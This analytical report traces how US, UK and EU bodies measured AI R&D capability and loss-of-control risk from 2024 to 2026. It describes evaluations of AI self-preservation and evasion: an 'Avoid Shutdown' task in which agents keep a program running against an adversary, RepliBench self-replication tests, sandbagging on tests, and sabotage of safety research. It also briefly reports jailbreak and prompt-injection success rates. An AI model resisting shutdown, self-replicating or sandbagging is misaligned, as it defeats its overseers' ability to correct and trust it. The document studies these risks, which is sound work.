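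Sonnet succeeded on 66% of the software engineering tasks, against 64% for its predecessor, and on 47% of the general reasoning tasks, against 35% for the best comparison model. It scored 5% on machine learning, where the comparison models scored zero. UK AISI calculated the 5% by averaging the success rates on only two tasks. Sonnet fixed the broken training run in two of 20 attempts, or 10%, and failed all ten attempts at removing duplicates.

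Sonnet scored 57% on US AISI's machine learning tasks and 5% on UK AISI's. The scoring rules explain part of the difference. US AISI gave credit for any improvement over the baseline, whereas UK AISI counted an attempt as a success only if it earned more than 80% of the available marks. If US AISI had applied a similar cutoff to Sonnet's average score on each task, it would have passed only one of the nine, predicting Parkinson's disease symptoms. The British tasks also took experts an hour or more and had less of the solution prepared in advance.

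UK AISI staff read some of the attempts and found that Sonnet tried a wider variety of solutions to the duplicate-removal task than the other models did. But it never tested its programs on a small part of the data or measured which parts of the programs were slow. More generally, it tended to go straight for a plausible solution instead of running experiments to find out what was wrong. An agent that works this way can do well when a good standard method exists, as it does for most of the American tasks, but badly when it has to find a method by experiment.

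*MLRC-Bench* (2025), a later test, had a similar result. It gives agents open research problems from machine learning competitions and uses a similar scale, from a baseline to the top human participant. The best of five models, an experimental version of Google's Gemini, closed 9.3% of the gap between the two. The upgraded Sonnet did best on most of the tasks, but it failed badly on one and had a lower average than Gemini.

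The public summary of the Sonnet test includes the 57%, 66% and 47% results but omits the 5% result, and the institutes gave no reason for the omission. Thirty attempts is a small sample for a headline result, and UK AISI acknowledged that some recorded failures might have been technical faults. But the omitted result was the one closest to AI R&D, and without it a reader of the summary would have thought the model considerably better at improving AI systems than the full evidence suggested.

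### The same tests on o1

In December the institutes published a second report with the same structure. The table below shows its main results next to those for Sonnet. The best comparison model varies by row.

| Test | Sonnet | Best comparison | o1 | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US machine learning tasks | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |
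| UK machine learning | 5% | 0% | 2% | 2% |

Under the same conditions, o1 and Sonnet were practically level at improving machine learning models. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) ran Sonnet again for the o1 report, and it scored 48.6%, against 47.7% for o1. Someone who read only the two public summaries could easily conclude that o1 was nine points worse.

Sonnet's own score had fallen by almost nine points within weeks, although the model had not changed. The fall must be due to the new budget, changes to the agent, or chance. The text of the o1 report refers to nine tasks, but the results table lists only eight, omitting the one on house prices, and the averages match eight. The missing task cannot explain the fall, because Sonnet had averaged 57.8% on the same eight tasks the first time.

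Scores on single tasks shifted much more. On the task of speeding up a language model, the older Sonnet scored 47% in the first report and 3% in the second. The standard errors do not capture such shifts because they mainly cover the choice of tasks, and the institutes acknowledge that they do not cover changes in the agent's design. A nine-point shift for an unchanged model is nearly as large as the gap between the two Sonnets in the first test. That gap grew to 18.6 points in the second test, or about three standard errors in a task-by-task comparison. The October model was probably better than the June one, but the first test was too small to show it.

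In the o1 report, o1's average score rose from 48% to 81%, and Sonnet's from 49% to 73%, when US AISI counted only the best of ten attempts at each task. Choosing the best attempt with the same data used for the final score inflates the result, though US AISI thought the effect was small. The public summary gives only the lower averages, but the higher ones may be more relevant to AI R&D because a company with plenty of computing power can run an agent ten times and keep the best model.

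On the British software tasks, o1 had a success rate of 50%, compared with 67% for Sonnet. The version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, and they could only partly work around this. The biggest difference was on a family of tasks in which the agent has to notice that some of its tools are faulty. o1 succeeded on these 24% of the time and Sonnet 72%, which accounts for about seven of the 17 points between their overall scores. The institutes made no claim about how other versions of o1 would perform.

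The public summary again omitted the machine learning result, which was 2% for both models. Each model fixed the broken training run once in 20 attempts, so the apparent decline in Sonnet's score from 5% to 2% comes from a single attempt.

### A shutdown test among the software tasks

One of the software engineering task families in the o1 report, "Avoid Shutdown", has little to do with ordinary software engineering. The agent must make sure that a program keeps writing a certain value to a file after the agent has stopped running. An adversary tries to prevent this, for example by ending the processes the agent has started. In one version, the agent cannot see the adversary's code.

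On average, o1 succeeded in 11% of attempts and Sonnet in 21%. With ten attempts at each of the 28 variants, o1 solved 57% of them at least once, and Sonnet solved 71%.

The agents were following instructions, so the results don't show whether either model would choose on its own to resist being switched off. They measure a precursor capability that matters mainly for loss of control, but UK AISI averaged them into its published software engineering score. A model that became better at surviving a shutdown would therefore have received a slightly higher software engineering score.

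### What the institutes warned about

In both reports, the institutes warned readers not to take the results as a sign of whether a system "is safe or appropriate for release". The findings were preliminary, covered only a few areas, and applied to one version of each model at one time. Judging the size of a risk would also require information that the tests did not collect.

Several of the limits the institutes listed suggest that the models were more capable than the results showed. The institutes had little time with each model and spent far less on each attempt than a human expert would have cost. Users would probably find better prompts and tools after release. Automatic scoring could fail a good solution over a formatting error, and UK AISI did not check every attempt by hand.

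Other limits could have made the tests overstate the systems' abilities. Some of the tasks were public, so leaked answers might have inflated the scores. US AISI also called its tasks relatively narrow and self-contained, and wanted future tests to reflect more of what engineers do. It recommended studying how developers use AI systems in their daily work, which would help show whether systems with higher scores speed up research.

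Neither report gives a score at which the institutes would have become concerned. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* did describe a plan to set capability thresholds, decide in advance which test results would count as crossing them, and link each threshold to a specific path to harm. It also warned that nobody could translate test results into an assessment of risk without such detailed risk modelling. In 2024, that work had not yet produced a published threshold for AI development.

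### The reasons the institutes gave

Both reports explain in nearly identical words why they cover software and AI development. AI is changing so fast that it is hard to build a reliable science of AI safety, and AI systems increasingly help their developers filter data, run experiments and find bugs. The first reason US AISI and UK AISI gave for measuring this is that it "aids understanding of AI progress and AI risks generally".

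The second reason is misuse, since a general-purpose model might help someone develop "AI systems specialized to cause harm". The institutes give the example of a model that is not useful for cyberattacks itself but can help build one that is. This is very close to the narrow reading of the memorandum's clause on automating the development of models with "such capabilities". The wording stayed the same after Biden signed the memorandum, so the new mandate seems not to have affected how the institutes publicly justified these tests.

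The institutes were even vaguer in their summaries for general readers, where they wrote only that advanced AI systems could be used to make existing technologies more effective, which could be a reason for hope as easily as for concern.

The two technical reports and their summaries do not contain the words "self-improvement" or "loss of control". The closest they come to either idea is a remark about the pace of change. If AI systems speed up AI development, and fast development already makes safety science difficult, then automation should make safety science more difficult. The institutes stated both premises in a single sentence but did not draw the conclusion.

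UK AISI's founding documents had listed the ability to create more powerful AI systems as a possible route to losing control, and *Early lessons* still had a separate category for autonomous systems that might act in ways that limit human oversight. The joint reports replaced that label with one that describes a skill without specifying the danger. Perhaps the two governments found a neutral name easier to agree on, though neither has explained the choice.

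The American side also had no obvious partner for testing AI development. No department was already responsible for the automation of AI research, as some were for cyberattacks and disease. In the o1 exercise, specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped US AISI with the cyber tests, and others from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. The institutes named no agency that had helped with AI development.

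OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), the safety document published on the day of the release, puts similar tests of the same model under a different heading, "Model Autonomy". OpenAI justified the category on the grounds that autonomous models could let people carry out misuse on a large scale, and that models need autonomy to improve themselves, copy themselves out of the developer's control, and acquire resources. One of the tests, MLE-Bench, consists of 75 machine learning competitions much like the American tasks, and OpenAI wrote that it used MLE-Bench to track progress towards self-improvement.

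OpenAI rated o1's autonomy risk as low, the bottom level of its scale. The evidence had much the same weaknesses as the governments' tests. With ten attempts at each competition, o1 did worse than its preview version, which won at least a bronze medal in 37% of the competitions. The models did very well on questions from OpenAI's interviews for research engineers, but OpenAI noted that the questions take about an hour, while real machine learning research takes a month to more than a year.

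## January 2025 to May 2026: American software tests become a measure of competition

President Trump signed an executive order on AI three days after revoking Biden's. According to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Trump's order called for the United States to keep its dominance in a global AI race and commissioned the plan. The US AI Safety Institute meanwhile kept its name and, formally, the testing tasks in Biden's national security memorandum.

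On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's statement on the change (2025) of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. CAISI would be the AI industry's main contact in the government, help companies write voluntary standards, and test their models by agreement. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* describes the center's primary role as "more or less the same" as before. That seems fair of the daily work, but Lutnick had changed what the center would test for.

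### The end of "system autonomy"

Lutnick told CAISI to "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list in Biden's memorandum began with the same three examples in the same order, but it also included system autonomy and a catch-all for other risks, which Lutnick left out. System autonomy had been the best basis in that list for testing agents that do research by themselves.

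Lutnick could not repeal Biden's presidential memorandum, which stayed in force for another year, so the older tasks still formally applied. CAISI's staff presumably paid more attention to Lutnick, since he ran their department as Secretary.

The word "demonstrable" also made loss of control harder to include. A tester can demonstrate a cyber risk by having a model break into a practice network, but nobody can safely demonstrate AI research moving too fast for humans to supervise, and the best available evidence is about precursors. A tester can easily demonstrate that an agent trains a better model, but Lutnick applied "demonstrable" to risks, so an official would still have to argue that this skill is a risk.

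Under the statement, CAISI was also to look for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' AI systems, which describes systems acting against the people who use them. An American agent that secretly sabotaged its developer's work would fall outside this task. CAISI was also to assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems and the state of international AI competition, and staff did not have to identify any danger before running a test for that assessment.

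### The Action Plan

The White House published its plan on July 23, 2025. CAISI counts seventeen tasks for itself in it. The ones most relevant to testing, which appear in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an archived copy of the text, were to:

- evaluate frontier AI systems for national security risks, together with their developers and with agencies expert in cyber, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosives risks
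- assess security weaknesses and foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems, along with American and adversary capabilities, the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of competition
- study Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points
- help collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects
- build and update evaluations related to national security
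- help the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, with research on interpretability (working out why a model behaves as it does), AI control and robustness to attack.

The plan does not mention automated AI R&D, autonomous models or loss of control, either in these tasks or elsewhere. The term "AI R&D" appears only in the name of a strategy for federal research spending. The research on AI control comes closest to the concern about loss of control, but the White House justified it on the practical grounds that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense and other work where lives are at stake. The White House also noted that models can increasingly formulate hypotheses and design experiments, and treated this as an opportunity for science.

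The White House described coding ability as a possible danger in a passage on protecting critical infrastructure. It expected better coding and software engineering to make AI systems more useful for both cyber offense and defense. CAISI could therefore have justified a software test by the risk of misuse alone.

The plan's introduction offers the best opening for a wider mandate. Its three signatories wrote that the country must prevent the misuse or theft of its technology "as well as monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". They clearly meant something beyond misuse, and AI systems speeding up their own development could qualify. But the sentence does not specify who should do the monitoring, and the only recommended action that covers it is the general instruction to keep national security evaluations up to date. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action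 Plan*, welcomed the section on frontier risks but noted that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out.

By December 2025, a CAISI recruitment page listed cyber, chemistry and biology under capability evaluations. It listed general capabilities under "Assessing the state of AI", along with comparisons of American and foreign models and studies of how their capabilities might evolve. Those studies could easily include automated AI research, which affects how fast capabilities evolve, but CAISI did not mention it.

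### DeepSeek and Kimi in 2025

In its first published comparison, released on September 30, 2025, CAISI tested three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. In NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Lutnick concluded that "American AI dominates".

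The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1, the best of the DeepSeek models. The main software test was SWE-Bench Verified. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a later report on another Chinese model, describes it as 489 real problems from 12 public code collections. The agent receives the code and a description of a requested change, and has to make the change. Opus 4 scored 66.7%, GPT-5 scored 63.0% and V3.1 scored 54.8%. Opus 4 therefore led V3.1 by 12 percentage points, which means it solved 22% more tasks. CAISI used a second software benchmark, Breakpoint.

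In software engineering, Lutnick's conclusion did not hold for models that anyone could download and modify. Gpt-oss, the only such American model in the comparison, scored 42.6% on SWE-Bench Verified, well below the Chinese model V3.1.

CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 to reach a similar level across 13 performance benchmarks. The announcement includes no estimate of how many months DeepSeek's models lag behind American ones. Much of it concerns security. With a common jailbreak (a trick for getting around safeguards), DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. CAISI also found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many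 inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K2 Thinking on November 6, 2025. CAISI (2025) published its evaluation five weeks later and called the model the most capable from a Chinese developer at the time of its release. CAISI compared it with the same American models as before, but left out GPT-5-mini. Kimi scored 56.2% on SWE-Bench Verified, 1.4 points above V3.1. CAISI's later standard errors for this test range from 1.4 to 2.8 points, so the difference is weak evidence that Kimi was better.

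Kimi did better on other tests. It scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity test, compared with 36.7% for V3.1, and its score of 93.1% on one set of mathematics problems was the highest in the comparison. CAISI did not publish a cost comparison or an estimate of Kimi's lag in months. It reported that one month after release, Kimi had a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same point.

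### DeepSeek V4 and the eight-month lag

The third evaluation, published on May 1, 2026, used more careful measurement methods. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It chose the benchmarks before seeing the results and kept one of the two software tests private.

In PortBench, the private test, an agent must rewrite a working command-line program in another programming language. CAISI then runs hidden test cases on the new version and reports the share it passes. The main software engineering results from the three evaluations were as follows.

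| Chinese model | Test | Score | Best American score | Cost comparison | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | SWE-Bench Verified | 55% | 67% (Opus 4) | One US model 35% cheaper | None given |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | SWE-Bench Verified | 56% | 67% (Opus 4) | None given | None given |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 81% (GPT-5.5) | V4 cheaper on 5 of 7 tests | About 8 months, all domains |
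| DeepSeek V4 Pro | PortBench | 44% | 78% (GPT-5.5) | Not compared | As above |

Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 79% on SWE-Bench Verified and 60% on PortBench, and OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored 73% and 41%. GPT-5.5 led V4 by 7 points on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and by 34 points on PortBench, which is private. If the scores are independent and have the standard errors given in the GLM-5.2 report, these gaps are about 2.2 and 5.7 standard errors.

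DeepSeek's V4 and GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, have almost the same pair of scores, so the pattern is not peculiar to DeepSeek. V4 may have seen some of the public problems during training, but the pattern could also arise because PortBench is harder and better at separating strong models from weaker ones. The later section on company evidence returns to the doubts about SWE-Bench Verified.

CAISI estimated the lag with a method from educational testing, item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has one capability level θ, and each task has one difficulty level δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

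p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its own capability. CAISI estimated all the levels together from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, and rescaled them so that 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a given task. V4 came out at 800, GPT-5.4 mini at 749, Opus 4.6 at 999 and GPT-5.5 at 1260.

GPT-5.5's lead of 460 points means its odds of solving a task are 3^(460/200), or about 12, times V4's. If V4 solves a particular task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. Their average scores differ less because benchmarks include tasks that are easy or nearly impossible for both models. CAISI then plotted the best American and Chinese models against their release dates and found that American models had passed V4's level about eight months earlier, around the release of GPT-5. V4 had matched models that were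 only two months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose.

The eight-month estimate covers five domains, which CAISI weighted equally, so software engineering made up a fifth of it. On SWE-Bench Verified alone, V4 scored 74%, well above the 63% CAISI recorded for GPT-5 in 2025. Unless changes in the test setup explain the difference, V4 was less than eight months behind on that test.

For the cost comparison, CAISI looked for American models that were neither much worse than V4 on public benchmarks nor much more expensive per token. Only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. On tasks that both models solved, V4 cost between 53% less and 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini, depending on the benchmark. CAISI left out PortBench because its cost method could not yet handle partial scores. The result was less favorable to American companies than September's, and CAISI's decision to publish it is some evidence that the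 competition mandate had not corrupted its measurements.

### No machine learning research

None of the software tests in these evaluations required machine learning research. In 2024, by contrast, the American institute had asked agents to build better-performing models, and the British institute had asked them to repair a failing training run. SWE-Bench Verified includes scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library, but fixing a fault in it is ordinary software maintenance. CAISI still used SWE-Bench Verified and PortBench for GLM-5.2 in July 2026. When CAISI and the British institute jointly evaluated Kimi K3, a later model, they included CAISI's tests of exploit development, which is also a misuse skill.

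PortBench is especially unlike research because the agent has a working program to copy, which shows it the correct behavior. Porting is still useful to AI developers, for instance when they want to rewrite a slow program in a faster language, but it belongs to the coding step, already the best-tested part of the research cycle.

These choices suit a ranking because CAISI needed tasks that it could run on dozens of models and score automatically, while research tasks are slow and use a lot of computing power. But the ranking does not show whether V4 or GPT-5.5 could do better than the 5% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored on the British machine learning tasks in 2024.

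### What a ranking changes

For someone worried about loss of control, a high score on an AI R&D test is a reason for closer supervision, especially if the model is the most advanced in the world. Someone comparing countries will see the same score as good news if the model is American. Lutnick's reaction to the DeepSeek results shows that this second reading comes naturally to an official whose job includes promoting American industry. The two readings also call for different responses, since a government that finds itself behind will want its companies to go faster.

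A ranking also compares models with each other, whereas loss of control depends on what the best models can do. If the leading American and Chinese models both became able to automate twice as much research, their order would not change. According to the V4 evaluation, the American frontier had moved from about V4's level to GPT-5.5's in roughly eight months, which raised the odds of solving a given task about twelvefold. CAISI presented this distance as an American lead. A team looking for signs that AI was speeding up its own development would have wanted to know why the frontier had moved so far in that time and how much of the work AI systems had done.

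Comparing models and testing for a dangerous capability also require different test conditions. To compare models fairly, CAISI controlled the agent programs and token budgets, allowing 500,000 weighted tokens for SWE-Bench Verified and a million for PortBench. A test for a dangerous capability should seek the most a model can do, with a larger budget, repeated attempts and an agent program tuned to that model. A company automating its own research would surely use all three. CAISI's SWE-Bench Verified scores were lower than other testers', which it attributed to its prompts, agent program and budgets.

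Finally, the published comparisons focused on the wrong models for detecting loss of control. They evaluated Chinese models that were behind the frontier and already public, using American models as the baseline. The first signs of automated research would more likely appear in an unreleased model at a leading American company.

### The case for measuring competition

There is nevertheless a serious case for ranking countries. The White House expected that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. The case is stronger if AI systems can speed up the research that produces their successors, because a small lead could then grow into one that rivals cannot close. Which country leads should also matter to people who fear loss of control, because the American government has little power over how a Chinese laboratory supervises its research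 agents.

A reliable estimate of the lead also helps a government decide how much delay to accept for the sake of safety. Suppose a company needs three extra months to check whether its research agents are trustworthy. Officials who relied on DeepSeek's figures, which implied a lag of two months, might refuse to support the delay for fear of falling behind, but on CAISI's figures the company could take the three months and still be well ahead. Races can start when one side overestimates a rival, so independent measurement could reduce the pressure to rush or skip such checks.

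The lead also matters for misuse. In the Action Plan, the White House argued that risks in American frontier models preview what foreign adversaries will soon have. If an eight-month lag held for a particular skill, a dangerous ability found in an American model in May would reach a Chinese model the following January. V4 is an open-weight model, so people can download it and remove its safeguards. Defenders would therefore have those eight months to fix software flaws and prepare other defenses.

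Competition is also a secure basis for a testing institute. It allowed CAISI to keep measuring general capabilities under an administration that distrusted the word "safety", without first having to prove that a capability was harmful. A future government that wanted to test AI R&D for other reasons would inherit experienced staff and earlier results.

These are good reasons to compare countries, but they support different tests from those CAISI published. If the lead matters because automated research could widen it, CAISI should compare how well American and Chinese models do research. An average that includes high school mathematics problems is a poor substitute. CAISI could have added this comparison under its existing tasks. Its planned work also includes studies of how much AI raises people's productivity, and it could run one on AI researchers. The competition mandate therefore gives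 CAISI enough authority and a strong reason to measure AI R&D, but no reason to treat an American model's success as a warning and no guidance on how to respond.

### The agreements of May 2026

Four days after the V4 evaluation, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for testing before and after public release and for other research. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*, the agreements build on earlier partnerships that CAISI had renegotiated to match Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan.

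The stated scope is "national security-related capabilities and risks". NIST named no specific capability, as in the 2024 announcement of the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. That announcement mentioned feedback on safety improvements, while the new one mentions "voluntary product improvements" and the government's understanding of AI capabilities and international competition. The wording is broad enough to cover AI R&D tests but does not require them.

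Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that refusals do not hide what a model can do. This matters more for tests of weapons and cyberattack capabilities than for tests of AI R&D, since models seldom refuse to debug a training run. CAISI's agreements with developers also allow testing in classified settings, and staff from across the government can take part through an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce. According to NIST, the agreements also leave room to respond quickly to further advances in AI.

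By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with developers, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. It had therefore tested the kind of system that might first automate research. NIST's list of the center's announcements includes no report on a pre-release test of an American model after the December 2024 report on o1, so outsiders could not tell whether any of these evaluations had measured a model's ability to do AI research.

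## 2025 and 2026: Britain and the European Union tie the tests to loss of control

Britain's AI Security Institute has told the public more about AI R&D than its American counterpart. In December 2025 it published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of tests of more than 30 advanced systems. Until then it had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

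### Three groups of autonomy tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) sorts its autonomy tasks into three "risk areas": precursor skills, simplified AI R&D and simplified self-replication. It ties the AI R&D tasks to the danger of AI "dramatically increasing the rate of AI development".

The danger in the AI R&D group is speed, and it doesn't require a malicious user. A year earlier, in its joint reports with the Americans, the same British institute had justified similar tests by the need to understand AI progress and the chance that someone would build a harmful model.

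The institute keeps the details of its high-risk tasks secret to prevent misuse, so outsiders cannot judge how closely the AI R&D tasks resemble real research. The tasks may well be based on the 2024 task families, such as the one in which an agent had to repair a failing training run. The word "simplified" suggests that they are still much simpler than a real project.

Staff normally run each task ten times with each model. A task that the model completes in three of the ten runs scores 0.3, and the model's overall result is the average across tasks. The institute's trend lines show the best result so far, so they never fall.

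An average success rate of 40% can describe two different models. One might complete the same 40% of the tasks every time and never complete the rest, while another might have a 40% chance at every task. If the second model's attempts were independent, it would complete nearly all the tasks at least once in ten tries at each, because 1 − 0.6^10 is about 0.99. A company that could recognize a good result would get much more research out of the second model.

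### Hour-long software tasks

In late 2023, the best models succeeded in fewer than 5% of their attempts at software tasks that would take a human expert at least an hour. By mid-2025, they succeeded in more than 40%. Experts estimated how long each task would take a person.

This range matters because an agent saves time only if it succeeds often enough. Suppose a researcher can do a task in an hour, needs ten minutes to brief an agent and check its work, and has to do the whole task whenever the agent fails. With a 5% success rate, the researcher spends an average of 10 + 0.95 × 60 = 67 minutes per task, which is longer than working without the agent. With a 40% success rate, the average falls to 46 minutes, a speed-up of about 1.3. At 90% it would be 16 minutes, and the researcher would work almost four times as fast. On these assumptions, agents would have slowed researchers down in 2023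 but made them modestly faster by 2025.

UK AISI describes the tasks as "well-scoped", meaning that someone else had already decided what the agent should do. The tasks belong to the coding step of the research cycle, so the headline figure is better evidence about software engineering than about AI R&D. The institute plots its AI R&D results on a chart but does not discuss them in the text.

The scores probably understated the models' true abilities. UK AISI often lacks access to the tools for training a model further. It also uses less computing power per attempt than it could, and does not always build an agent program suited to the model. On SWE-bench, a public test of software repairs, the best outside agent programs raised the average success rate by almost 40% over a basic program in late 2024, although the gap later narrowed.

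### The chapter on loss of control

Unlike the joint reports of 2024, the Trends Report has a chapter on loss of control. UK AISI wrote that models might behave in ways nobody intended, and that in the worst case people could irreversibly lose control of them. UK AISI tracks capabilities that would help a system evade human control, and the chapter covers two of them.

The first is self-replication, which the institute tests with its own benchmark, RepliBench. Its 20 evaluations include passing banks' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of them, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at copying themselves onto a new machine and staying there.

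A real system would have to complete all of these stages in sequence without anyone noticing. If it had a 60% chance of completing each of four independent stages, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. The institute thinks the models it tested are unlikely to succeed under real conditions.

The other capability is sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. It could affect every score in the report, since a model that hid its research skills would look safer than it was. UK AISI found that models can sandbag when told to. It also searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs of unprompted sandbagging and found none, though a few models had noticed the test and changed their behavior. The search relied on the reasoning that models write out as they work, so it could have missed sandbagging that a model didn't mention there.

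The chapter does not cover AI R&D, even though the chart of the three task groups refers readers to it for more on the autonomy tasks. The institute names the acceleration of AI development as a risk and tests for it, but has not publicly explained what a given score would imply for human control or said what score would concern it.

### After the change of name

The British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025, according to a note added to the institute's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024). The new name might suggest a narrower focus on attackers and weapons. The United States made roughly that change four months later, when Lutnick left system autonomy off his list.

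Britain's AI Security Institute continued its work on loss of control. In March 2025 it published its approach to technical solutions for "misuse and loss of control". In April it published RepliBench, which it filed under "Autonomous Systems", its label from 2024. By February 2026 the Alignment Project, a funding program that the institute runs with partners, had raised £27 million for research on keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions.

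None of the posts listed on the AI Security Institute's blog for January to October 2026 announces new AI R&D scores, so its latest public results on the subject seem to be those in the Trends Report, which covers models released up to October 2025. Ten of the posts from those months have "cyber" in the title. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes how the institute updated its trend for cyber tasks. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of the tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, and two later models exceeded that trend. The revision raises the implied growth over a year from 2.8-fold to nearly sixfold. If research skills sped up in the same way, the 40% figure is badly out of date, but the cyber trend is only weak evidence that they did.

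The institute's new name does not explain the gap well, because the Trends Report appeared ten months after the change. A better explanation may be that models made alarming progress in cyberattacks in 2026, and that the institute still gives governments and companies results it does not publish.

Two of the 2026 projects come close to AI R&D. In April the institute described tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research. These tests address loss of control, and they concern what a research agent would choose to do more than how skilled it is. In October the institute reported on whether coding agents can rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. Rebuilding these tools is AI development, but the institute treated the skill as a misuse risk, filing the work under chemistry and biology and asking what it meant for controls on access to such tools.

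### Loss of control in European law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes special legal duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or others with an equivalent impact. The Commission's explanation of the Act, reproduced by IEU Monitoring (2024), lists "unintended issues of control over autonomous general-purpose AI models" as one example. The law presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the figure in Biden's 2023 order.

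The details are in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted for the Commission and published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) describe the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* as a guide to demonstrating compliance with the Act, though following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets the same obligations.

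The code lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Providers must also look for other risks themselves, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, keeps a copy of the English text, titled *Safety & Security Chapter*. Appendix 1.4 defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". According to the appendix, this risk may emerge from sources including self-replication, deception, and "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems".

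Appendix 1.3.1 also lists "capabilities to automate AI research and development" among the capabilities that may be sources of systemic risk. It lists the capabilities to self-replicate and self-improve separately. The AI research entry does not contain the word "autonomously", so it also covers a model that mainly speeds up human researchers.

Unlike the tasks listed in Biden's memorandum, neither passage depends on malice. A company that follows the Code has to consider whether even an honest, obedient research agent could lead to a loss of control, although it may conclude that people still have enough control.

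### From a named risk to a source of risk

According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the first draft of the Code listed automated AI R&D as a separate systemic risk, alongside loss of control, because it could greatly speed up AI development and lead to unpredictable results. The final list of four systemic risks does not include it.

The first draft treated acceleration as a risk in its own right, whereas the final text requires a company to ask whether automated research could lead to loss of control or some other harm. A company whose research agents tripled the pace of progress could reasonably conclude that the risk of losing control was acceptable if its engineers could still stop and correct every model, even though regulators and other companies might have far less time to adapt.

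The Code still takes pace into account. It lists high velocity among the features that make a risk systemic, meaning that the risk can materialize faster than measures against it can work. The drafters also asked that the Code be interpreted according to its purpose, and that doubts about its list of risks be settled by considering how likely and how severe the harm is. An official who wanted to ask about acceleration could justify doing so much more easily from this text than from the phrase "such capabilities" in the American memorandum.

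A definition in words does not specify what to measure. Apollo Research, the organization behind the insider-trading demonstration, notes that the term "loss of control" now appears in several laws and company policies, but policymakers lack an "actionable, shared understanding" of what it means.

### What a company must do with a score

Under the Code, an AI R&D score becomes part of a sequence of decisions:

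1. The company treats loss of control as a risk of its model and writes scenarios for how it could happen.
2. It tests the model with up-to-date methods. It must give the model the kinds of tools and agent programs it will have in actual use, and guard against sandbagging.
3. It defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It also estimates when a future model will exceed the highest tier reached so far.
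4. It decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a margin for weak tests and later improvements. If the risk is too high, the company must reduce it and assess the model again before proceeding.
5. It sends the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

Suppose a company defines a tier as the ability to carry a research project from idea to result without help, and its newest model does this in 30% of trials. In the American and British systems, a tester could report only the 30% figure. The Code requires the company to explain whether 30% reaches the tier after adding the margin and, if so, what it will do.

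The fourth step also applies inside the company. Signatories promise to proceed with the "development", market release or "use" of a model only if its risks are acceptable, and the Code's glossary defines "use" to include use by the company itself. This addresses the main weakness of tests run only just before release. The report to the AI Office must also describe how the company has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and how it plans to use AI in its development work over the next six months. Capability tests cannot supply this sort of evidence about research productivity.

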